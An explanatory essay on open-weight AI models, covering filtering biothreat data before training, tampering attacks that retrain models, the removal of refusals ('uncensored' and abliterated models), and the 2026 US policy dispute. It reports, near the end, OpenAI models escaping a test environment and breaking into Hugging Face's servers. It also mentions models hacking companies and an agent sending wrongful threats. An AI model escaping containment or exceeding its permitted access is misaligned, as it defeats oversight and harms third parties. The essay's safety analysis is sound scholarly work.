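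Pythia lets researchers study how a model learns by comparing copies saved at different points in training, and they know which text the model had been trained on by each point. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues still used a small Pythia model for experiments in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Researchers can now examine much stronger Llama and Qwen models, but without the full training data.

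Most of this research explains how models work but does not yet make them pursue the goals people intend. EleutherAI correctly predicted that outsiders would do useful safety research, but the evidence for this is much stronger in interpretability than in alignment itself.

### Leahy and Biderman

In an early interview for VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy called the falling price of convincing machine-made content "part of an inevitable trend" that EleutherAI's decision would not change. He thought the group's main influence would be to give academics access instead of leaving everything "locked inside industry labs".

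He then co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company with strict secrecy rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* argued that organisations training large models must be extremely cautious about advancing capabilities and bringing forward the arrival of powerful AI. Leahy is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI and has called for a worldwide moratorium on training frontier models, according to PrometheusRoot's online profile *Connor Leahy*.

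As head of Conjecture, he still supported outside research, arguing in the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* for giving access to people who could do valuable work. According to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*, he also joined the board of the new non-profit in 2023.

*The CEO has been inconsistent over time*, part of a critique of Conjecture, suggests a cynical explanation for his change of position: he promoted open source when that brought money and approval, and secrecy once he worked with more cautious people. His surroundings may well have influenced him, but that doesn't make either position wrong. EleutherAI's original argument made an exception for models that might be too dangerous, so someone who accepted that argument in 2021 could consistently oppose releasing much stronger models later.

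Biderman drew a different conclusion in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum. She called AI safety "a real and pressing issue" but said that keeping models closed only hides their dangers. She wrote that people could easily bypass the safety filters on commercial models, and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the models' limits. She wanted developers to disclose training data as well as weights, and the government to fund more computing for public research. She returned to the subject in July 2026 in an exchange with the policy writer Dean Ball.

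Her statement partly resembles Stallman's case against restricted licences. She argued that a developer can't know in advance which uses will be acceptable in every setting, so the people who deploy a model need enough information to judge for themselves. But unlike Stallman, she justified openness mainly by its results, such as better research and more reliable tests.

Leahy and Biderman agree that AI could be dangerous and that independent researchers should study it. They seem to disagree about whether companies will build more powerful models whatever anyone else does. Leahy wants a moratorium, which makes sense only if governments can stop those companies, so he must now reject the inevitability he described as a volunteer. If governments can stop them, a public release may undermine the limits he wants, because nobody can recall it. In her statement, Biderman largely takes continued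 development for granted and asks who will be able to inspect the results. If companies will go ahead anyway, keeping outsiders away from the models doesn't remove the danger and makes it harder to see.

### Removing dangerous biology before training

Biderman also had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford on how to make open-weight models safer. It tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone tampered with it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the weights.

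The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on relevant biology. About 91 percent of the documents passed this check. The researchers could then use a small AI classifier to select which of the others to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

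The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design as a Pythia model. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and left the text unfiltered for one version. For the version with the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, between 8 and 10 percent of the total.

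O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with public questions about biology related to biological threats, which experts had designed to be harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

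The researchers then trained the models further on biothreat-related text, as an attacker might. After up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models' scores had improved but were still well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing biology knowledge to the filtered models.

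O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone who can run it could presumably run it for longer. The researchers expected good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the test questions and related documents had cost more than $200,000 to produce. But they had not studied how much material a real attacker would need.

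Filtering also failed to stop models from using information supplied to them, and the filtered models could answer well when the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this problem. No combination of defences withstood attacks that used both further training and supplied documents.

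The method removes knowledge, which is only part of alignment. Earlier attempts by other researchers to filter toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without knowing any particular fact, so removing documents does less to prevent such behaviour. Their models were small, were not trained as chatbots, and answered test questions rather than carrying out laboratory work.

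### Improvements and second thoughts in 2026

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which can preserve more of the useful text around them. The paper describes filtering as safer than safeguards added after training. It also notes that a developer could restore the missing knowledge with fairly few resources, while an adversary would still need many.

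In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER*, making models worse at one subject while the models were still learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous topic. After removing the most medical fifth of the training text, they repeatedly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model of about one billion weights level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General ability fell only slightly, though ability in biology fell more.

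Even 2.09 million tokens is far less than the 300 million in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical writing, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model answered specialised questions. Medicine is also a much broader subject, and the filtered models had still been trained on plenty of biology. But the difference shows how much a safeguard's apparent strength depends on the test.

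Rosati and colleagues argue that the resistance to tampering reported in *Deep Ignorance* may not come from the missing knowledge at all, although they base this on short experiments.

One of the original study's two lead authors has also become more pessimistic. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. In 2025 he thought an attacker would gain little from giving a model documents, because the attacker could read them without it. He now thinks this was a mistake that came from reasoning about the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. An agent might also help an attacker who had the right papers but lacked the time or skill to use them. O'Brien still sees great benefits in open weights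 for safety research, and wants developers of open-weight models to invest immediately in better protection against tampering.

Filtering also gives developers more power over what people can learn from a model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that the same techniques can remove historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who filtered a public data set could influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. EleutherAI published the *Deep Ignorance* models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the text it had filtered out, so outsiders can't easily check what the filter removed.

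## Models without refusals, and the owner's claim to decide

Developers who filter dangerous text out of the training data limit what a released model can do, whatever its owner wants. Eric Hartford, a programmer who publishes open models, thinks the owner's wishes should come first. In 2023 he released several chat models after removing as many of their refusals as he could, and he defended this in a blog post. He was applying an old free-software belief, that a computer should obey its owner, to a model's trained behaviour.

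### Hartford's reasons

Many open chat models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, wrote that these refusals reflected American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive bias. He thought that no single set of values was right for everyone, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved a model of their own.

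He also complained that models refuse legitimate requests. A novelist may need scenes of torture and murder, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works, which is legal and very different from building one. He wanted "composable alignment", in which people start with a model that follows instructions without refusing and then add the values they prefer.

He argued most bluntly from property, saying "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster and knife did what he wanted, and he didn't want a program on his own machine arguing with him. He accepted that refusals were good in a public service like ChatGPT, where they also protect the company from legal and political trouble. He told readers that they were responsible for whatever they did with his models.

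Hartford then asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal, expecting it to be more civil than his human critics. He published its objections in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, including that extremists could use such models and that the models, unlike toasters, can have far-reaching effects on society. He thought both sides had some valid points but called his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

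### The obedient computer

Free-software activists had made a similar claim about hardware. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), Stallman asked who a computer should take its orders from. Media and computer companies planned to build a device with secret keys into computers, which would let outsiders decide which programs people could run and which files they could open. Stallman called this "treacherous computing" instead of using the companies' term, "trusted computing". The FSF's Defective by Design campaign opposes such restrictions, and the GNU Project's *Malware in Appliances* lists household devices that it says mistreat their users.

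Stallman's main complaint was that owners could not remove these restrictions, but the owner of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, as Hartford did. Stallman's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* defines a loyal computer partly as one that runs whatever the user installs and lets it do "whatever its code says to do". By that test, a laptop is loyal even if the model it runs refuses requests. The GNU Project's rule about nuisance code likewise allows developers to include refusals and Hartford to remove them.

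The writer Cory Doctorow gave a more practical defence of owners in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (2012). He argued that programmers can't foresee every situation in which their code will run, so the person in the situation should be able to overrule it. This explains better than a comparison with toasters what is wrong with refusing the novelist.

But Doctorow also saw that a victory for owners would not settle conflicts between owners and users, because people increasingly use computers that belong to someone else. Employers already monitored staff through company laptops, and he imagined a lender disabling a debtor's artificial legs. He admitted that he had no solution. A company that owns a model could likewise set it to mislead customers or report on employees, and the principle that a computer should obey its owner would favour the company.

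### How far the reasons go

Hartford is right that someone's values shape a model's refusals. But a commenter on his post pointed out that anyone who removes "biased" answers must first decide which ones are biased, and may introduce a different bias. The variety of cultures is also a better argument for offering a choice of models than for offering models that refuse nothing, since most of the groups Hartford listed would presumably want a model to refuse to help poison someone.

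His legitimate uses show that some refusals are too broad. A model could write violent fiction and still decline to give working instructions for a bomb, so the novelist doesn't need every refusal removed. Some professionals need more of them removed than the novelist does. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research, and the terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter says police might use an altered model to simulate attacks.

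Composable alignment depends on owners adding their own values, but there is little public sign that they do. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 1,643 public applications that used or recommended models without refusals. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16 percent each. None of the main categories consisted of models adapted to a particular community's values, although people may adapt models this way privately.

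The property argument gives owners a strong claim against a maker who wants the final say over their machines, but a much weaker claim to use those machines in ways that affect other people. Owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to use it on a neighbour. Hartford accepts this limit when he holds users responsible for what they do.

### Aligned with whom

People who argue about whether a model is aligned often have different beneficiaries in mind. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. The system has failed at direct alignment if the polarisation dismays him, but only at social alignment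 if he knows about it and doesn't care.

Korinek and Balwit treat the person who builds a system and the person who runs it as one "operator", but these become different people when a company publishes weights. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) separates the user, the developer and society, and describes how a system can favour one at another's expense. For example, a developer might have an assistant manipulate its users, or a user might benefit from an assistant in a way that harms society.

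Hartford argues from ownership that when a user and a model's maker disagree about a model on the user's computer, the user should decide. The argument does not cover people who own neither the computer nor the model, and Hartford leaves their protection to the user's conscience and the law.

He also used "alignment" mainly to mean refusals and political slant. He called his preferred starting point "unaligned", but kept the training that taught his models to be helpful and obey the user. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, he was trying to improve direct alignment.

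### A novelist, an attacker and an agent

Hartford's strongest example is the novelist. When a model refuses to write a murder scene, it protects its maker's reputation but hinders the writer, and nobody else is at risk. A company that runs a public service has some excuse for such refusals, because people disguise harmful requests as fiction or even as poems. But a novelist shouldn't have to prove her profession to use a model on her own computer.

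The argument fails when the user wants to harm someone else, because that person has a strong claim to be left alone, whoever owns the computer. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the requests it monitored to image tools on Hugging Face were sexual, and that 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These figures come from image generators on a shared platform, so they don't describe how people use language models at home. But they show that requests aimed at other people can be common when a tool does little to stop them.

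Hartford would answer that the user is to blame, which is true, but blaming the user may come too late to help the victim. Refusals stop many harmful requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found that unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 80.0 percent for 20 modified ones. A determined user can switch to a modified model, but someone acting on impulse might not bother.

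Hunter worries more about models encouraging users than about the information they provide. He has seen altered models cheerfully praise a bomb plot, and he fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Hartford's comparison of models to knives and lighters doesn't cover this risk, because those tools can't encourage anyone.

The third case involves an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks largely by itself. Suppose a shopkeeper tells one to collect unpaid bills, and it sends legal threats to everyone on an old list, including customers who have paid. The shopkeeper owns the computer, chose the model and asked for nothing harmful, so the agent has failed its owner as well as the customers.

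Korinek and Balwit give a similar example, in which a developer tries to prevent racial bias in a hiring program by leaving race out of its training data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and discriminates anyway. Removing refusals would not have helped, because the program had not refused anything. Removing them makes a model more willing to do what its owner asks, but no better at working out what the owner wants or at avoiding side effects. It might also have removed the shopkeeper's last protection, if the original model would have refused to write the threats.

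Removing a model's refusals can also change decisions unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models, from Google and Alibaba, with copies altered so that they no longer refused most sensitive requests. Over 18 weeks, each model repeatedly predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The originals never refused this task, so removing only the refusals should not have changed the predictions. Yet the altered Google model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the altered Alibaba model 7.4 points more often.

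Both altered models also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own predictions, though stated confidence fell slightly in one and rose in the other. None of the four models had any real skill at predicting the market. Fafuła concludes that anyone who uses such a model as an agent is using "a measurably different decision-maker". He tested two model families, one developer's alterations and one kind of decision, so the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

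This result is awkward for Hartford because it concerns the owner's control. An owner who wanted only to stop the refusals also got a more optimistic agent, and would probably not have noticed. Doctorow said that control requires knowledge. He described phones that let people run any program without being able to verify it as offering "freedom, but not certainty". Altered models have the same problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers test the model they release, but no mechanism exists for testing altered versions before people use them.

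### How common these models have become

Researchers count models without refusals in different ways, but they agree that the number has grown quickly. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 on Hugging Face by July 2025. The number of new ones rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month in March 2025. The average they report, 15,461 downloads per model, is misleading because the most downloaded models on their list include general ones such as Mistral 7B and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which people also download for ordinary research.

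10a Labs separated newly altered models from copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Between January 2024 and early March 2026 it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a new tool made the work much easier in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, so these numbers are approximate.

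Models without refusals are a small share of open models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models, so the originals and copies that 10a Labs found make up about 0.6 percent. Sokhansanj found that the top 5 percent of providers accounted for over 60 percent of downloads of such models, although one person may download the same model several times. Hartford's own Dolphin models powered 30 percent of the applications that 10a Labs examined.

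10a Labs classified a quarter of those applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. It called the rest ambiguous, because people could use them for either harmful or legitimate purposes. These figures don't show how many people used the applications or whether anyone was harmed.

### What defenders and critics say now

Hartford wrote about models far weaker than today's. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could…*, reports that Anthropic tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called models without refusals "certainly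 problematic". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought it unhelpful to offer everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into computers, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. In October it took down a model whose creator had advertised it for attacks. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not tell Stokel-Walker why. Takedowns also have limited effect. 10a Labs found that after one prolific account disappeared from the site, copies of its models remained available elsewhere.

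Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, has no such doubts. He told NPR, in the story Michigan Public republished, that AI models are tools and that criminals use them as they use other tools. He objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, which he said creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in".

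That remark suggests that a company's refusals can put off some of the developers whom openness attracts. But a company that publishes its weights may appeal to someone like Weidmann even if it trains its models to refuse many requests, since he can remove the refusals, which he couldn't do with a closed company's model.

Weidmann also makes an argument about society, which is missing from Hartford's ownership claim. He says that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". This gives people who don't own a model a reason to want others to have one. But it assumes that wide access would restrain the powerful, who could run the same models on far more computers. It also has little bearing on the shopkeeper's agent, which would have sent the same letters whoever held power.

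## The 2026 dispute over open weights and concentrated power

In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Opponents of the restrictions made a broader version of Weidmann's argument that keeping capable AI in a few hands would entrench the powerful. Most were technology companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, but a digital-rights group that campaigns against Meta also supported them.

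### Washington's reaction to Kimi K3

On 16 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thought it had cut the gap with the best closed American models to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, most likely six.

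For a year, parts of the Trump administration had wanted to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all these proposals, but some of those officials had left by July 2026.

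K3 also gave the administration a new grievance. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios still defended open models and ordinary distillation. Lambert thought distillation had contributed relatively little to K3. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that K3 was much worse at hacking than other frontier models. This weakened the case for urgent action, but AISI's later tests of K3.1 Pro removed that reassurance.

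The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that senior officials then discussed sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the officials decided to focus on making American models more competitive.

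A ban would also have faced legal problems. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the Entity List restricts exports to a company but does not stop Americans from downloading a file the company has published. Banning the file under emergency economic powers would have run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts had cited when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Rules for cloud companies and government purchasing were more likely to survive in court.

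The best-known protest was Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and EleutherAI were among the many signatories, but Anthropic was not. The signatories admitted that nobody can control weights after they are released, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

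The letter begins with the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, although nobody used that label until 1998. The signatories then discuss competition, lower costs, customers' control and American leadership, but don't claim that users have a right to change their software. Neither the FSF nor the Software Freedom Conservancy signed.

In early August the administration finished a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. It said the scheme did not restrict open models once they were released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they might later extend the scheme to open models.

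### Ball's warning about "AI communism"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the most widely discussed argument against a world of open models. In a post about K3, he argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress, and that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him calling that future "a dystopian hellscape". Lambert says Ball personally supports open models.

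His claim about slower progress rests on a plausible mechanism. Suppose a closed laboratory spends $12 billion on a model. If no free model matches it for a year, the laboratory can recover the money by earning $1 billion a month above its running costs. If a free equivalent appears after four months, the laboratory must earn $3 billion a month before then. Investors who doubt that it can will put less money into the next model. Ball seems to conclude that governments would have to pay once private investors stopped.

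Lambert agreed that open models would reduce closed laboratories' profits and slow their investment, but he welcomed this because he thought it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities and leave less power with any one company. He didn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

Stout disputed the prediction about communism, pointing out that private companies already supply open-source software that anyone can use for free. Linux copies many functions of Windows, yet companies have built Android and much of the cloud business on it. Companies can give away one product because it increases demand for another.

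This is a good answer to the final step of Ball's argument, and Nvidia, Meta and DeepSeek have all published models for private reasons. But Linux is an imperfect comparison, because many companies can each contribute a little code to it, while the developer of a frontier model must pay for an enormous training run before anyone can use the model. Free models could therefore reduce investment substantially without making the state the only provider.

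Other replies were less substantial. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* quotes the investor Martin Casado, who called Ball's claim a stupid thing to say. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. OpenAI signed the industry letter about a week after Ball's post, so it did not publicly adopt his pessimism about open models.

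EleutherAI's Stella Biderman also answered Ball. Her earlier statement to the Senate forum raises the question of outside scrutiny, which his economic argument leaves out. Even if closed laboratories would invest more in a world with fewer open models, outsiders would have less opportunity to examine what they built.

### Zuckerberg's essay

On 10 August Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his own case for distributing AI widely. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. In the essay, he argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's interests and values conflict. He wants people and businesses to have many different AI agents that compete with and restrain one another. He thinks the most dangerous outcome would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models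 and keep them for themselves.

He also opposed restrictions on Americans' use of foreign open models. He wanted American models to win by being better, and asked the government to loosen limits on distillation and training data. But he supported export controls on chips, which slow the Chinese developers of such models.

Zuckerberg defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals and values instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits. Hartford held a similar view but also wanted owners to be able to remove those limits. Zuckerberg's definition covers what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, and he relies mostly on competition between agents to protect everyone else.

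He argues that people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use personal agents, developers will have solved this kind of alignment. That doesn't follow, because people often trust products whose faults they can't see, and an agent could serve its user faithfully while harming others. Wide use would probably expose many faults, but it might not reveal that an agent behaves differently when it has much more power.

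The digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, which it calls surveillance capitalism, but it agreed with Zuckerberg about centralisation. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, said everyone needs capable open-source AI, partly to understand and resist systems that manipulate or profile them.

But Lane added that if everyone who uses AI relies on Meta's, "even if it’s fully open source, then we will have lost". He suspected Meta of copying Google's Android strategy of gaining users with open software and then adding parts that only Google controls. Lane's fear is reasonable, because a company can publish a model's weights and still control the apps, accounts and personal data that most people depend on. Meta had also kept its strongest model closed since April, and in the essay Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" open models.

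### The argument and its objections

Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories make versions of the same argument:

1. Control of advanced AI gives people great power over others.
2. If developers keep their best models closed, a few companies and governments hold that control.
3. Publishing weights spreads control to many more people.
4. Spreading it does more good than harm.

If all four premises are true, developers should publish their best models and governments should let them.

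Critics doubt that the owner of a very advanced AI would control it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. If nobody can, publishing such a system would spread the danger without giving its owners any power.

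Zuckerberg replies that rival AIs would restrain one another, but he acknowledges a serious problem with this argument. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same chips. If its owner had 2 percent of the world's computing power, it would then have about twice as much effective computing power as everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing power to keep up and reserve most of it for ordinary people's goals. A few companies would still own the chips, and everyone else would depend on them to keep that promise.

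Governments can also regulate companies that keep their models closed, so closed development need not leave those companies with unchecked control. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the commentary on the essay, accuses Zuckerberg of offering a false choice and lists audits, liability and public research as alternatives. Regulators can inspect a bank's accounts and fine it, for example, even though it keeps its software secret. Zuckerberg worries that governments may abuse power too, and Sacks fears that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Published weights would still be available if regulation failed in either way, which is an advantage over relying on regulators alone.

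People also dispute how much releasing a model's weights spreads control. *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) argues that a few companies keep most of the computing power and data needed to build large models, and often benefit when outsiders build on their tools. Even running such a model is expensive. Compressed to half a byte per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people would have to rent access from a company that owns that much hardware.

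They could still choose among several such companies, none of which could withdraw the model from everyone. Customers of a closed model have no similar protection if its owner raises the price or closes their accounts. Publishing weights therefore spreads control over how people use existing models, but does much less to spread control over what developers build next.

Wider use of AI is also different from wider participation in governing it, a distinction made in *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). A company that publishes a model still makes that decision alone, and the release may affect people who never wanted it. Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. That is better than leaving the decision to one executive, but the public has no vote, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls Meta.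 Openness lets users change a model without asking anyone, but it gives the people those users might harm no say in those changes.

Even if openness spreads control, it could make the race to build advanced AI more dangerous. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, accepts that openness could make a monopoly less likely, but warns that closer competition could discourage caution. A laboratory six months ahead can spend four months on extra safety work and still be first. If openness cuts its lead to two months, the same work would put it behind. Zuckerberg's essay supports this concern. He calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and accepts that a laboratory with a longer lead may sometimes do better to spend more time on new risks.

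Ball's argument suggests the opposite effect, since lower profits would leave closed laboratories with less money for the race. Both effects could occur together, making the race slower but closer. Bostrom was also considering openness about research methods and code, which may help competitors more than weights alone.

A balance among many owners might also be unstable. Platformer's column *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television drama, where a ruling family splits and both sides keep their dragons (the columnist discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic). Zuckerberg compares his balance of power to democratic government, in which competitors mostly obey the same laws. That balance would need courts and police that could still enforce those laws against people with very capable AI.

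### A cybersecurity superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg's best-known example is hacking. He writes that if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses, and all systems would become safer than they are today.

The first half is convincing, but the second depends on who searches first and whether anyone installs the repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a defender's AI finds 95 of them. If an attacker's equally good AI searches independently, it will almost certainly find at least one of the remaining five, and one may be enough for an attack. But if both sides use the same model and it always finds the same flaws, a defender who searches first can remove every flaw the attacker would have found.

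Early access for defenders is more helpful than equal access. Zuckerberg's policy proposals reflect this. He wants laboratories to give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help use them, so that it can secure important systems before the models are released. He also says defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers. These suggestions are sensible, but they depend on some people having better AI than others, which his example leaves out.

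Repairs also take time to reach people. A large technology company can update its servers in hours, but a small hospital may have old equipment that nobody can update without interrupting treatment. Zuckerberg draws a parallel with courts, which he thinks would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. In court, however, a judge hears both sides before anything happens, whereas a hacker can attack without waiting for the hospital to prepare.

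Zuckerberg expects the problem to disappear once AI makes most of the world's code "verifiably secure". That would be a great improvement, though attackers could still deceive employees or look for unverified code. His prediction also gives little indication of how safe people would be in the meantime.

An incident that July gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The attack came from a closed laboratory, which undermines the idea that keeping weights private is enough for safety. Zuckerberg also cites Hugging Face as a company that relied on open models to repair weaknesses, though the defenders were responding to a break-in that had already happened.

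Stout makes a more practical case for giving defenders open models. He argues that billions of devices can't each rely on a $200-a-month subscription, but local models could cheaply check for phishing and review security logs. Lambert adds that American closed models limit what users can do in cybersecurity, so banning open ones could leave American defenders with weaker tools than foreign attackers. Both arguments are good reasons to oppose a ban on current models, but they don't show that every future release would help defenders more than attackers. Lambert thinks publishing a model that no other model could match would be seriously risky.

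The comparison with hacking is weakest for biology. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Everyone would remain vulnerable in the meantime, because vaccines can't be developed and distributed as quickly as software updates.

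Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would put more effort into controlling physical materials and speeding up new medicines, and would change his strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Controlling materials is useful whether or not developers publish weights. But waiting for harm is a weaker plan for an open model than for a closed one, because a new policy would not affect weights already published.

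### What safety advocates want instead

Many people who worry about AI safety also fear concentrated power, but they often differ over whose power worries them. Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than America's and use it for military superiority or domestic repression. He thinks it makes no difference whether such models are open, since a government could train the most dangerous one in secret. Free-software advocates worry more about the companies that make their tools, and publishing weights addresses that fear much more directly than it addresses Amodei's.

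Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is consistent with Amodei's denial, because a company can seek limits on its competitors' chips and distillation without asking for a ban on open weights. Those limits would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing the developers of the strongest open models. His security reasons may still be sincere, but his remedies would leave much of the power over AI with a few American companies, including his own.

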